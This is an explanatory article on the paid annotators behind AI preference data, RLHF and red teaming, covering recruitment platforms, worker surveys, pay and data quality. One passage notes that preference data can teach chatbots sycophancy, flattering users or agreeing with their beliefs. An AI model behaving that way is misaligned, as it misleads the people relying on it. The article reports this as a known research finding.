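# Crowdworkers behind AI preference data and safety tests

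## What do paid annotators do for AI training and safety testing?

Companies that build AI chatbots pay large numbers of people to rate and correct the chatbots' answers and to try to provoke harmful ones. Many are crowdworkers, who do small online tasks, such as rating a text or filling in a survey, and are paid per task or per hour. Others are specialists on contract, such as doctors who grade medical advice. All of them are usually called annotators, a term for anyone paid to label, rate, compare or write model outputs.

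Paid annotators help train AI models and test their safety. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on how the models were tested, Anthropic describes engaging workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". Preference selection produces training data. Safety evaluation and adversarial testing show how a model behaves when someone asks it for something harmful or tries to trick it.

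### From one comparison to a trained chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which words come next. This makes it fluent, but its continuation of a question may be a wrong answer, a rude one or another question. Developers would like to train the model directly to give the answers people want, but Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that nobody can write down what people want as a precise formula. People can look at two answers and pick the better one, which is far easier than writing a good answer themselves. Records of these choices are called preference data.

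Suppose an annotator asks how much ibuprofen a small child can safely take and gets two answers. Answer A explains that the dose depends on the child's weight and refers the parent to the package. Answer B is twice as long and gives a single number in a warm, confident tone. The annotator picks one. In the interface Anthropic built for its early work on Claude, annotators marked their choice on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, with no midpoint for a tie, and could add notes. The conversation usually continues from the chosen answer, so one chat can yield several comparisons.

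Before training, developers commonly reduce the eight-point rating to two outcomes, A won or B won, which discards most of the detail. The record shows only which answer a person preferred, and both answers may have been wrong.

The developer uses a large collection of these records to train a second model, the reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and returns a score. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that annotators chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. It can then score answers that no person has read. The chatbot answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes the chatbot more likely to produce the kinds of answer that score highly. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Feeding the machine*, a journalistic account of the data industry, credits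 RLHF with giving ChatGPT its humanlike fluency.

Annotators therefore influence the chatbot indirectly but very widely. If enough of them prefer answers like B because they are long and reassuring, the reward model will give high scores to length and reassurance, and the chatbot will produce more of both, even on subjects unrelated to ibuprofen. Lambert lists wordiness among the known biases of preference data, along with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with what they already believe.

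Annotators work in rounds. Developers alternate between collecting data and training so that annotators compare answers from a recent version of the model, because each model has its own patterns of response. In Lambert's example of a smaller contract, worth about $500,000, data arrives weekly for six weeks, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than the late ones. Teams probably spend millions of dollars on data that is never used in a final model.

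Some preference data involves no human annotators. In mathematics, software can mark the correct solution as preferred, and in many other domains a language model can compare the responses. It is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from AI.

### The other jobs

A chatbot usually learns from examples before it learns from comparisons, and annotators have written many of those examples. Early chatbots relied heavily on carefully written human answers to prompts, which the models learned to imitate. According to Lambert, human writers now focus more on prompts and on tasks hard enough to challenge the best models. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, says that the services of Mercor, a company that supplies annotators to AI developers, also include writing rubrics (scoring sheets for a model's work)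 and building simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

Annotators have other roles in safety work. In red teaming, they deliberately try to make a model behave badly, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions for a crime. Someone then reads the result and decides whether it is harmful. Developers can use those labels to count failures and to train filters.

People can also be test subjects. A human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without AI, which matters a great deal if the task resembles a step towards a weapon. Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks draws on such trials and on red teaming by panels of experts and non-experts. In one exercise, five biologists with PhDs, working with language model specialists, had 16 hours to devise ways of resisting engineered pathogens. The exercise tested whether such teams could match world-leading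 specialists.

Finally, people can supply the human baseline against which a developer judges its model's performance. For a test of designing and modelling RNA sequences, Anthropic compared Claude Mythos 5.1 with 57 people from what it calls the leading edge of the US labour market for machine learning in biology. These participants are very different from anonymous crowdworkers, but the choice of people matters just as much, because a weaker group would have made the same model look stronger.

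### Three ways to find the people

Developers and researchers recruit annotators through open marketplaces, research panels and data vendors. These channels differ in who selects the workers, who sets their pay, who checks their work, and how much the buyer learns about them.

On an open marketplace, anyone can post tasks and registered workers pick the ones they want. The best known was Amazon Mechanical Turk, or MTurk. Amazon's *Participation Agreement* describes the site as a venue and disclaims responsibility for screening customers or workers. Amazon left any selection of workers to the customer, whom it called a requester. The requester also set the fee for each task and decided whether to approve the result. Workers earned nothing for rejected tasks. Amazon forbade rejection without good cause but declined to settle disputes. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI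 Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026), a former full-time worker and an organiser on the site, recalls mass rejections of finished work and account suspensions caused by faulty algorithms.

The requester knew little about a worker beyond an account number, a track record on the site and the worker's typed answers to questions. Workers promised to use their own judgment and not to replace it with automated tools. Chatbots later made that promise much harder to enforce.

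A research panel is a vetted list of people who take studies for pay. Prolific, a large one, checks a government identity document against a live video selfie before it admits anyone. Prolific's *Methodological Justification Pack* reports that 13% of waiting-list applicants receive an invitation and 55% of those invited pass onboarding, so about 7 in every 100 applicants are admitted. This figure reflects researchers' demand as well as applicants' quality, because Prolific invites people according to which demographic groups and kinds of expertise researchers currently want. A capable applicant may wait for months because the panel already has enough similar people.

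Researchers on Prolific set the pay, which must be at least £6 or $8 an hour, and approve or reject each submission. Prolific's accepted grounds for rejection include failing an attention check, a question with a known right answer used to catch people who are not reading. Prolific checks participants' identity and monitors their conduct over time, while researchers judge the answers in their own studies. Researchers see a pseudonymous ID with limited demographic, screening and performance data. Prolific generally does not let them ask for names, addresses or social media accounts.

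Data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit and manage annotators for AI developers. The vendor chooses the annotators, and at Mercor every candidate sits a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent. The vendor advertises a rate for each job and pays the annotator out of what the developer pays. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the news site The Information.

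The vendor and developer agree on long written instructions, and the developer's staff examine the batches of data as they arrive. Lambert describes vendors repeatedly failing to deliver what they had promised until the customer threatened legal or financial action.

Private contracts determine how much a developer learns about a vendor's individual annotators, and outsiders learn very little. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* graded what Anthropic had published about its Claude 4 models. It gave the company no points for naming its main sources of human-generated data, publishing the instructions to annotators, or disclosing how it pays workers and where they live. Anthropic answered that it uses in-house teams and various outside vendors, and that further details are proprietary. It does publish wellbeing standards for crowd work. As of 2026, Lambert knows of no open-model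 developer that has released its human preference data in full together with the methods used to collect it.

### From Mechanical Turk to professional vendors

MTurk began as an internal Amazon tool. According to IEEE Spectrum, the company needed a way to have many people work in parallel on jobs that were easy for humans but hard to automate. Amazon opened the system to other businesses in 2005. It was named after an 18th-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, called the service "artificial artificial intelligence".

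Typical tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) were labelling data, transcribing audio and answering surveys, often for a few cents each. Amazon's product documentation put the workforce at more than 500,000 people in 190 countries. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) points out that this was not a recent count, and Amazon did not disclose how many workers were still active near the end. Customers included AI researchers such as the Allen Institute for AI, which used MTurk to build datasets that teach models common-sense knowledge.

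Amazon closed Mechanical Turk (MTurk) to new customers on 30 July 2026 and shut the site permanently on 30 September, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026). Workers had about five weeks' notice. Amazon cited only an internal assessment as its reason. Krista Pawloski, an organiser with the workers' group Turkopticon, told CNBC that Amazon had been putting fewer resources into MTurk while rivals drew workers away. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reports that researchers found in 2023 that many workers were using language models to do their tasks, which undermined the site as a source of human data. Both explanations are probably partly right, though Amazon has confirmed neither.

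The money had already moved to the vendors, whose workforces had changed too. Early in the AI boom, companies such as Scale AI hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labelling. Mercor was among the first to pay highly skilled Americans large sums to train models, and most of its competitors have since followed, according to TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share*. Vendors need skilled workers because, although almost anyone can tell a rude answer from a polite one, judging medical advice, as in the ibuprofen example, takes medical training. As chatbots improve, more of their remaining mistakes are ones that only a specialist notices.

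Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and about 91% of it came from companies that build AI models. In November the company raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive announced (Foody, 2026, *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*). Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, now contracts with lawyers, doctors and PhD holders to grade model answers. Hornstein and Weinberg put its gross revenue from AI training at an annual rate of nearly $1 billion (*Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*).

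This shift makes it harder to find out how good annotators are. Outside researchers have been able to test workers on MTurk and Prolific directly because anyone with a modest budget could recruit on MTurk, and still can on Prolific. They don't have the same access to professionals who work for a vendor. The MTurk workforce has since dispersed, and it is unclear how far results from it apply to a lawyer whom Mercor pays by the hour.

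### Four ways a pool can fail

A participant pool is the set of people from whom a study or data project recruits. It can be unrepresentative, unskilled, careless or not human. These faults do different kinds of damage, though people often call them all "bad data". The two answers about ibuprofen discussed earlier illustrate the differences.

An unrepresentative pool of annotators differs from the people the model is meant for. Its members may read both answers closely and understand them, but still want a different tone or degree of caution from the parents who will eventually ask the question. Buying more comparisons from the same pool only gives the developer a more precise measurement of the wrong group's preferences.

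Annotators who lack the relevant skill will often choose a worse answer because it sounds authoritative. They do so in good faith and fairly consistently, and they may agree with one another, so high agreement does not prove that they are right. In red teaming, attackers who do not know how to break a model will report few failures, which makes the model look safer than it is.

Carelessness is in some ways the easier fault to correct. If an annotator clicks at random, the errors don't consistently favor either answer, and a developer can partly offset them by collecting more data. This works less well when careless annotators share a shortcut, such as always choosing the longer answer, because the reward model can learn the shortcut.

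The last fault, a pool that is not human, takes several forms. Prolific distinguishes fake accounts, simple scripts and AI agents that complete whole surveys from real, verified people who let a chatbot write some of their answers. It considers this last group the most common AI-related concern. Their chatbot-written answers tend to be fluent and attentive, so they can pass checks that would catch a careless person. In preference data, this means the developer pays for human judgments but gets a language model's. In an uplift study, if members of the group without AI use it anyway, the difference between the groups will tend to shrink, and the study will understate how much AI helps.

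Fixing one problem may not fix another, and may make it worse. An identity check can confirm that an annotator is a real person, but not that they know anything about children's medicine. Hiring paediatricians would solve that problem, but would make the annotators even less like the parents who will be asking the questions.

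## Who are the annotators?

The best-documented preference data came from very few people. In 2022 papers, OpenAI reported that about 40 contractors produced the human data for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, and Anthropic reported that roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied most of the comparisons for an early assistant. The workforce has grown enormously since then, but public information about it has not grown as much. Much of that information comes from two surveys of American workers, one run by a union and an advocacy group and the other paid for by a data vendor.

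### OpenAI's 40 contractors

OpenAI found its contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers, and through Scale AI. The contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate, ranked four to nine model-generated answers to each prompt, and carried out the main evaluations of the finished models (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Most of the prompts in the ranking data came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what a stranger had wanted, and Ouyang, Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors may sometimes have guessed wrong.

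Screening had four parts. Candidates flagged sensitive passages in a set of texts and ranked several answers by quality, and the researchers compared both with their own judgments. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored the replies out of seven. Finally, candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that could do this across many groups, but it could not legally hire people by demographic criteria, so it relied on the candidates' own assessments. The rough pass marks were 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and six out of seven for the replies, though the final choice was subjective.

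This procedure favoured people who already judged text much as OpenAI's researchers did. That is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it narrows the range of opinion before the annotators start comparing answers.

OpenAI then sent the contractors a voluntary, anonymous survey, and roughly half the team replied. There were only 19 respondents, so each person accounts for about five percentage points in the results. Filipinos and Bangladeshis made up 22% each, and Americans 17%. Nearly three-quarters were under 35. Seventeen had a university degree, including seven with a master's. The published results do not cover income or first language, although more than 96% of the training data was in English. Seventeen people agreed that the pay was fair and nobody disagreed, but they were answering a survey from the company that had hired them.

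An OpenAI project two years earlier had a quite different workforce. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the company recruited and trained its own annotators instead of using a site such as MTurk. They came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American than the later project's annotators. The recruitment channel probably explains much of the difference.

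The screened InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Random choices between two answers would agree about half the time. OpenAI also hired a second group from the same suppliers, who took no screening test and contributed no training data. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, even though one of the first group's screening tests measured agreement on rankings. This gives some reason to doubt that screening made the contractors more consistent, but the two groups may have rated different material.

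The second group also preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 by a wide margin. OpenAI then divided its annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The reward models predicted the choices of the group left out of training 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Ouyang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models did not simply fit the tastes of particular annotators. That seems right, but everyone in these tests came through the same two suppliers, so the results don't show whether people outside that pool would have chosen the same answers.

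### Anthropic's 20 busiest crowdworkers

Anthropic first recruited annotators on MTurk. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports that the team invited workers who lived in the US and held Amazon's "Masters" qualification, which marked people with a strong record on the site. The team had also tried the general and international MTurk populations and thought the quality of their work considerably lower. It based that judgment on spot-checks, not a systematic study, and excluded MTurk workers outside the US as a result.

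The researchers evaluated only the most prolific workers, about 20 people who together accounted for about 80% of the data, mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were. Those who did well became "select" workers, whom Anthropic kept on throughout the project. It hired others through Upwork after similarly light checks and banned a small number of people whose work was very poor.

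The select group eventually had about 30 members, roughly half from each site. The MTurk workers produced 80–85% of the group's comparisons in a typical week, so their preferences counted most. This was partly because they were paid by the task and Upwork workers by the hour, which gave the MTurk workers a reason to keep their conversations short. They also signed up for more work.

The project gathered about 162,000 comparisons across its stages. If 20 people supplied 80% of them, each made around 6,500 on average. The true numbers will differ because the workforce changed during the project, but a very large set of comparisons can still reflect the habits of very few people.

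Anthropic deliberately did not filter its workers by how often they agreed with others. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good at choosing between answers, and writing was easier to check. They largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

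Anthropic's researchers later found that crowdworkers agreed with them about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with similar projects, including InstructGPT. This is only a rough comparison, because OpenAI's 72.6% figure for InstructGPT measures agreement among contractors rather than between contractors and researchers.

The paper also gives a good reason not to treat low agreement as proof of bad work. Anthropic tried having crowdworkers review one another's conversations. As the conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between two answers became harder, and workers who often raised difficult subjects tended to get lower agreement scores. A company that dismissed the workers with the lowest agreement scores could lose those who ask the most demanding questions.

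Anthropic surveyed two groups about their backgrounds: 28 select workers and 115 general workers, who came from the same MTurk population and mainly did red-teaming tasks. Of the general workers, 82% were White and 64% had at least a college degree. Only one of the 115 identified as Hispanic, compared with nearly one in five people in the United States. The select workers were somewhat more varied in ethnicity and better educated, but none was over 54. Anthropic gave them its high-priority tasks, so the judgments of helpfulness used to train its early assistant came mostly from working-age Americans.

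### What counts as a good annotator

Another team instead worked to reduce disagreement. *BeaverTails* (2023) describes a dataset in which 70 full-time crowdworkers with commercial annotation experience judged whether a model's answers were harmful and which answers they preferred. At first the researchers and the workers disagreed a good deal about what makes an answer to a harmful question harmless. The researchers decided that their criteria were too simple and revised them, which raised agreement by about 15%. They also discussed difficult cases with the annotation company almost every day for two months, during which agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%. The researchers accepted a batch only if their inspection found at least 90% agreement.

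The BeaverTails workers were doing a different job from Anthropic's, so we can't conclude that they were better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that help describe the difference. Annotators may *extend* the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide *evidence*, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have some *authority* to decide how the system should behave, because they represent the people it will affect.

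If annotators are supposed to extend the researchers' judgment, the obvious test is whether they agree with the researchers. The BeaverTails threshold and most of OpenAI's screening fit that role. Agreement of 90% then shows that the workers have learned to apply the researchers' rules, but not whether anyone else would accept those rules. If annotators are supposed to show what a population thinks, some disagreement is part of what the data should record, and removing it makes the data worse.

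Anthropic's appeal to the wisdom of the crowd is closer to the second role, although its crowd was only about 20 people. Authority is the most demanding of the three roles. Coyne argues that it requires a random or representative sample of the population, and none of these workforces comes close to that. Coyne also finds that developers' technical reports often explain their choice of annotators only partly or not at all. If a company doesn't say what role it wanted its annotators to fill, it can be hard to tell whether it hired the wrong people.

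### Workers on marketplaces and panels

The Anthropic survey is a poor guide to MTurk workers as a whole. The MTurk workers in it all came from the US and held a Masters qualification, and the company tried to pay everyone well above California's minimum wage. Most requesters probably paid less. UCLA Anderson Review mentions an estimated median wage on MTurk of $1.77 an hour. A worker's pay could therefore vary greatly between requesters.

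Prolific admits people to meet researchers' demand, so a profile of its participants partly reflects what earlier studies needed. Researchers can also restrict a study to people with particular characteristics. Even a perfect description of the whole panel would not show who took part in a given project, so each project has to report its own sample.

There is more evidence about European workers. Ter Hoeven and her team posted a short survey as a paid task on several platforms, and more than 5,000 people completed it. According to WageIndicator's *Ghostwork*, many were highly educated people at some distance from the ordinary labour market, such as migrants or people caring for relatives. This was a clever way to reach workers who have no common employer, but someone who takes tasks every day is more likely to see such a survey than someone who logs in once a month, so the results probably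 represent regular workers better than occasional ones.

### Two surveys of American data workers

The advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which organises Google's employees and contractors, surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, covers people at 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. The respondents include search-quality raters, writers and internet safety evaluators as well as AI trainers, so not all of them produce preference data.

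Respondents earned a median wage of $15 an hour and worked a median of 29 paid hours a week. The report multiplies these medians to get annual earnings of $22,620, which assumes 52 weeks of work. Part-time employees had a median wage of $14.60, while full-time employees and independent contractors earned around $21. Two-thirds of respondents also spent at least three hours a week at the computer waiting for tasks, and a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30% were paid anything for waiting. Someone on the median wage and hours who also waited eight unpaid hours a week would earn less than $12 an hour overall.

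Many respondents depended on this income, and for 45% the data job was their only one. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, and 22% had at some point been homeless because they could not afford housing. About a third had a disability, and several interviewees said they needed work they could do from home at hours they chose. Turnover was also high; half had been with their current employer for a year or less.

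The sample of 160 volunteers is probably unrepresentative. The organisers tested the questionnaire on union members, posted it on social media and passed it around worker networks. People with a grievance are more likely to see such a survey and to spend time answering it, and Google's contractors are probably over-represented. The results show that poor conditions exist at several large vendors but cannot establish how common they are, although Alphabet Workers Union (2025) presented them as showing that such conditions are widespread in American data work.

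Scale AI funded a much larger survey, whose sample has different weaknesses. In October 2025 the consultancy Oxford Economics emailed the survey to a random selection of US annotators on Outlier, Scale's own platform. Its report, *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025), analyses 914 replies. Random invitations are an advantage over an open call on social media, but the description of the survey's design gives no response rate, so readers cannot tell whether most of those invited replied or only the keenest few. Scale also advised on the questions, and annotators may have been reluctant to complain about the platform they work on, even anonymously.

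Of the Outlier respondents, 58% were women and about two-thirds were White. English was the main language of 84%, and 35% spoke more than one language besides their main one. The median age was between 35 and 44. Thirty percent spent fewer than ten hours a week on annotation, nearly half spent 20 hours or more, and 9% spent at least 40.

Annotation appears to be a sideline for fewer respondents than the summary suggests. The 94% it describes as engaged in other professional or academic activities includes full-time carers, retired people and those whose only other work was also freelance. Half of the respondents had a full-time job, a part-time job or a business of their own. Another 16% had only other freelance work and were looking for something steadier. Of all respondents, 87% used their earnings from annotation to cover living costs.

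The two surveys' findings on this point are closer than their sponsors' summaries suggest. In the union's sample, 55% had at least one other job, though that may include work for other platforms. In both surveys, some workers want extra money and others badly need it, but neither survey is reliable enough to show how large each group is.

| Group | People surveyed | Women | White | College degree |
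|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT contractors, 2022 | 19 | 44% | 32% | 89% |
| Anthropic's general workers, 2022 | 115 | 52% | 82% | 64% |
| Anthropic's select workers, 2022 | 28 | 46% | 68% | 71% |
| US data workers, union survey, 2025 | 160 | 52% | 80% | not given |
| US annotators on Outlier, 2025 | 914 | 58% | about 67% | 84% |

### Kenya and other lower-income countries

Both 2025 surveys covered only the US, so they cannot show that annotation has become mainly American work. Only about one in six of the InstructGPT contractors who answered OpenAI's survey were American, and Scale AI was one of the two companies that helped recruit them.

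Kenya is among the best-known sources of labour outside the US. AWU-CWA and TechEquity list it with India, Venezuela and the Philippines as places where researchers have documented data work, often for low wages and under traumatic conditions. Just Tech's *Data Work and Its Layers of Invisibility* mentions Sama, a company that has employed many labellers in Kenya, and puts the pay of such workers in Asia, Latin America and Africa at less than $2 an hour. This figure is a single upper limit for all three regions, and it doesn't show the workers' ages or education, or how much they contribute to today's preference data.

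Labelling violent text to train a filter is a different job from choosing between two chatbot answers. People who label violent text may have a large influence on what a model refuses to discuss and almost none on its tone or opinions. Public accounts of "data workers" often treat the two jobs as one, so it is difficult to say how much of the preference data reflects Kenyan workers' judgments.

### The professionals

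Vendors now advertise people with credentials, and some evidence suggests the workforce has changed to match. In an Oxford Economics survey of workers on Outlier, 84% of respondents reported having at least a bachelor's degree, twice the share in the US workforce. Four in ten reported a master's, a professional degree or a doctorate. Among those with jobs or businesses elsewhere, the most common fields were education and the arts, followed by business and computing, and nearly a third said they held senior positions. The survey was anonymous, however, so Oxford Economics could not check anyone's degree.

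Annotators with degrees do not necessarily use them in this work, so a vendor can truthfully advertise a highly educated workforce even if most of its tasks do not need the education. When Oxford Economics asked annotators which field they had contributed to most, the most common answers were language, creative writing and generalist projects, which together made up just over half. Biology accounted for 6%, mathematics for 5% and coding for 4%. Only 39% considered subject expertise among the most important skills for the work, while 94% chose attention to detail.

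One worker with a PhD told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that the company had been looking for experts in specific areas of biology and had brought in many people with doctorates. Apart from one task, they all did the same work as everyone else: "Non-PhDs, non-Masters are working on the same work." Another interviewee, a business specialist, complained that someone without that background had marked down their answer. Two interviews cannot show how often this happens, but they are a reason to ask vendors which tasks their experts performed, as well as how many experts they have.

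Mercor is the vendor most closely associated with highly paid specialists. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor has 30,000 contractors and, by the company's account, pays them more than $4 million a day. That averages about $133 per person per day, but we can't calculate an hourly rate from it because some contractors may work for an hour and others all day. The average could also combine a few surgeons on very high rates with thousands of people on modest ones.

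The daily total Mercor pays its contractors is hard to check because Mercor is a private company and does not have to publish audited accounts. Its revenue for the first half of 2026, and the share that goes to contractors, imply payments of roughly $2.3 million a day. The newer daily total could still be right if business grew steeply during the year. Mercor also does not have to publish an audit of its contractors' qualifications.

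The size of the workforce is uncertain. AWU-CWA and TechEquity think the companies behind the largest models probably rely on tens of thousands of data workers. Oxford Economics estimates the industry provided "earning opportunities" for about 200,000 people in the US alone in 2024. The larger number covers all kinds of annotation, including images and audio, counts everyone who earned anything at all, and depends partly on Scale's own data.

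### What AI developers disclose

A developer could answer many of these questions by publishing a table of its annotators' backgrounds, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did in 2022. Anthropic's 2022 paper gave a full breakdown by age, ethnicity, education and disability, along with the recruitment sites and the rate of agreement. Anthropic's recent system cards contain much less. The cards for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each have a section headed "Crowd workers". The section in the Sonnet 5 card must be less than a page long, because it begins on the same page as the sections on training data and usage policy.

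Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have tried to get developers to say more through their Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on what they make public. The first edition, in October 2023, rated ten developers on 100 questions, including whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labour, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a marked drop from the year before.

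Part of the drop may come from changes in the test. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions, including some about how companies acquire their data, and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. A company could lose points without becoming more secretive. An average across 100 questions is also a poor measure of openness about annotators, because a developer may disclose a lot about a model's capabilities but nothing about the people who rated its answers.

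Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted reports on their own models, including OpenAI for o3 and Google for Gemini 2.5. The index team wrote the reports for six others, including Anthropic. A company that files its own report can reveal new information, whereas the index team has to work from what it can find. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, and the reports on o3 and Gemini 2.5 cannot show who supplied the feedback for those.

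## Do pay and screening make annotators pay attention?

Suppose a customer on an open marketplace pays $3 for a task that takes 20 minutes to do carefully, so a careful worker earns $9 an hour. A worker who skims can finish in five minutes and earn $36 an hour, as long as the customer accepts the work. Rejected tasks pay nothing, but the customer has to reject 75% of the rushed ones before the skimmer's earnings fall to $9 an hour. At a 50% rejection rate, skimming still pays $18 an hour.

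This assumes that careful work always passes and that another task is always waiting. If the customer mistakenly rejects one careful task in ten, careful work pays only $8.10 an hour, and the break-even rejection rate for rushed work rises to 77.5%. A shortage of tasks lowers that rate. A worker with no other task to do gains only 15 free minutes by rushing. If those minutes are worth $1 to them, careful work is the better choice once the customer rejects more than a third of rushed work.

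*Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), which used MTurk workers to check some of its results, cites this incentive as its reason for planting one attention check among every ten questions.

### What changes the sum

Hourly pay removes both the reward for speed and the penalty for slowness, so companies that use it tend to want some other control, such as a time limit.

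A bonus for good work helps less than one might expect. If the customer in the example pays everyone the $3 and adds a bonus only for careful work, the bonus has to reach $9 before careful work pays as well as skimming. Few studies offer a bonus close to three times the basic fee. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 experiments in which crowdworkers made decisions with help from AI. Of the 88 that described their payments, 47 combined a basic fee with a bonus, and most gave no reason for the amounts they chose.

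The prospect of future work is a much stronger incentive. Suppose an annotator expects to earn another $4,000 from a project. Rushing one task saves 15 minutes, worth $2.25 at the rate they earn when working carefully. If rushing carries a one in a thousand chance of removal from the project, it costs them $4 on average, which is more than the time saved is worth. This only deters annotators who believe careful work will keep them on the project and who can't return under another name.

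There is less evidence that higher pay makes people more careful. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023) summarises early MTurk research, which found that personality questionnaires were about as internally consistent as in-person ones even when workers received one cent. But internal consistency, which measures whether people answer related questions alike, is a poor test of care. Shimoni and Axelrod (2025) point out in *Assessing the quality and reliability of the Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) data* that someone who gives similar answers to everything can score very well on it.

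### MTurk, Prolific and the survey panels

Most direct comparisons of platforms used data from before 2025, and several came from companies with a stake in the result. In 2022 a team from Prolific compared its own participants with those from MTurk, two commercial survey panels (Qualtrics and Dynata) and CloudResearch, a company that sells vetted access to MTurk workers. Prolific scored highest on attention. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) notes that the team had switched off the filters CloudResearch recommends, and that CloudResearch's own staff got better data when they repeated the study with the filters on. Even Prolific's *Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* reports that CloudResearch did marginally better than Prolific once the filters were working.

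*Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk* (Kay, 2025) used a simpler test. In 2024, Kay gave four groups of Americans the same questionnaire, with 27 pairs of contradictory statements such as "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk". The groups were 100 people from Prolific, 100 from Connect (CloudResearch's own panel), 400 from MTurk with no filter, and 600 from MTurk who had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%.

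If people read the statements, those who agree with one in a pair should tend to disagree with the other, so the answers should be negatively correlated. For the two statements about talking, the correlation was −0.56 on Connect and −0.48 on Prolific, but +0.46 in the unfiltered MTurk group. In that group, 26 of the 27 pairs had a clear positive correlation, and so did 26 in the group with high approval rates. Random clicking would only have pulled the correlations towards zero. Kay attributes the positive correlations to careless people, who often choose the same option all the way down the page or alternate between neighbouring options to make the pattern less obvious.

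| Comparison | Measure | MTurk | Prolific | CloudResearch | Survey panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, 2022 | Failed at least one of two attention checks | 52% | 31% | 49%, filters off | 78% on both Qualtrics and Dynata |
| Kay, 2024 data | Tended to answer opposite statements alike | 48% with no filter, 43% with high approval | 0% | 1% on Connect | not tested |
| *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, 2025 | Average share of three attention checks failed | 24% | 7% | not tested | 21% on Qualtrics, 16% on Pollfish |

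Kay paid every participant $1.15, so the fee for this questionnaire cannot explain the gap, but general pay levels on each site might. Prolific required at least $8 an hour and Connect $6.50, while MTurk's minimum was one cent per task. These minimums probably attracted different people and led them to form different habits. Prolific and Connect also regularly screen their members for carelessness. Because people choose which site to join, the experiment can't separate the effect of screening from that of pay.

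MTurk could cost more than Prolific per usable respondent, even though researchers often paid MTurk workers less. Kay cites the 2023 comparison of MTurk, Prolific, CloudResearch, Qualtrics and a student sample, in which each usable respondent cost $4.36 on MTurk and $1.90 on Prolific. That calculation, however, assumed equal basic pay.

The largest recent comparison is *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), with 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Data quality was highest on panels that recruit their own members, lower on hybrid networks, and lowest on marketplaces that gather respondents from other sources. The difference between these types was several times larger than the effect of AI agents or of people using chatbots to improve their answers. The panels also cost the least for data that met the researchers' standards.

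Prolific paid for the study and employs two of its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Sean Westwood, a political scientist who declined to take part, objected that outsiders can't verify the study's tool for detecting AI because Prolific has not released it. That objection applies less to the findings about human carelessness, which came from separate measures and agree with Kay's findings, which Prolific did not fund. The study's ranking of the platforms is probably right, but its estimate of how much they differ needs an independent check.

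### Approval ratings

On MTurk, a worker's approval rate was the share of their submitted tasks that customers had accepted. It was meant to both discourage bad work and screen it out. In 2019, *Tapped out or barely tapped?* said that most workers tried hard because they feared rejection and a damaged reputation. At the time, many researchers accepted only workers with a rate of at least 95%.

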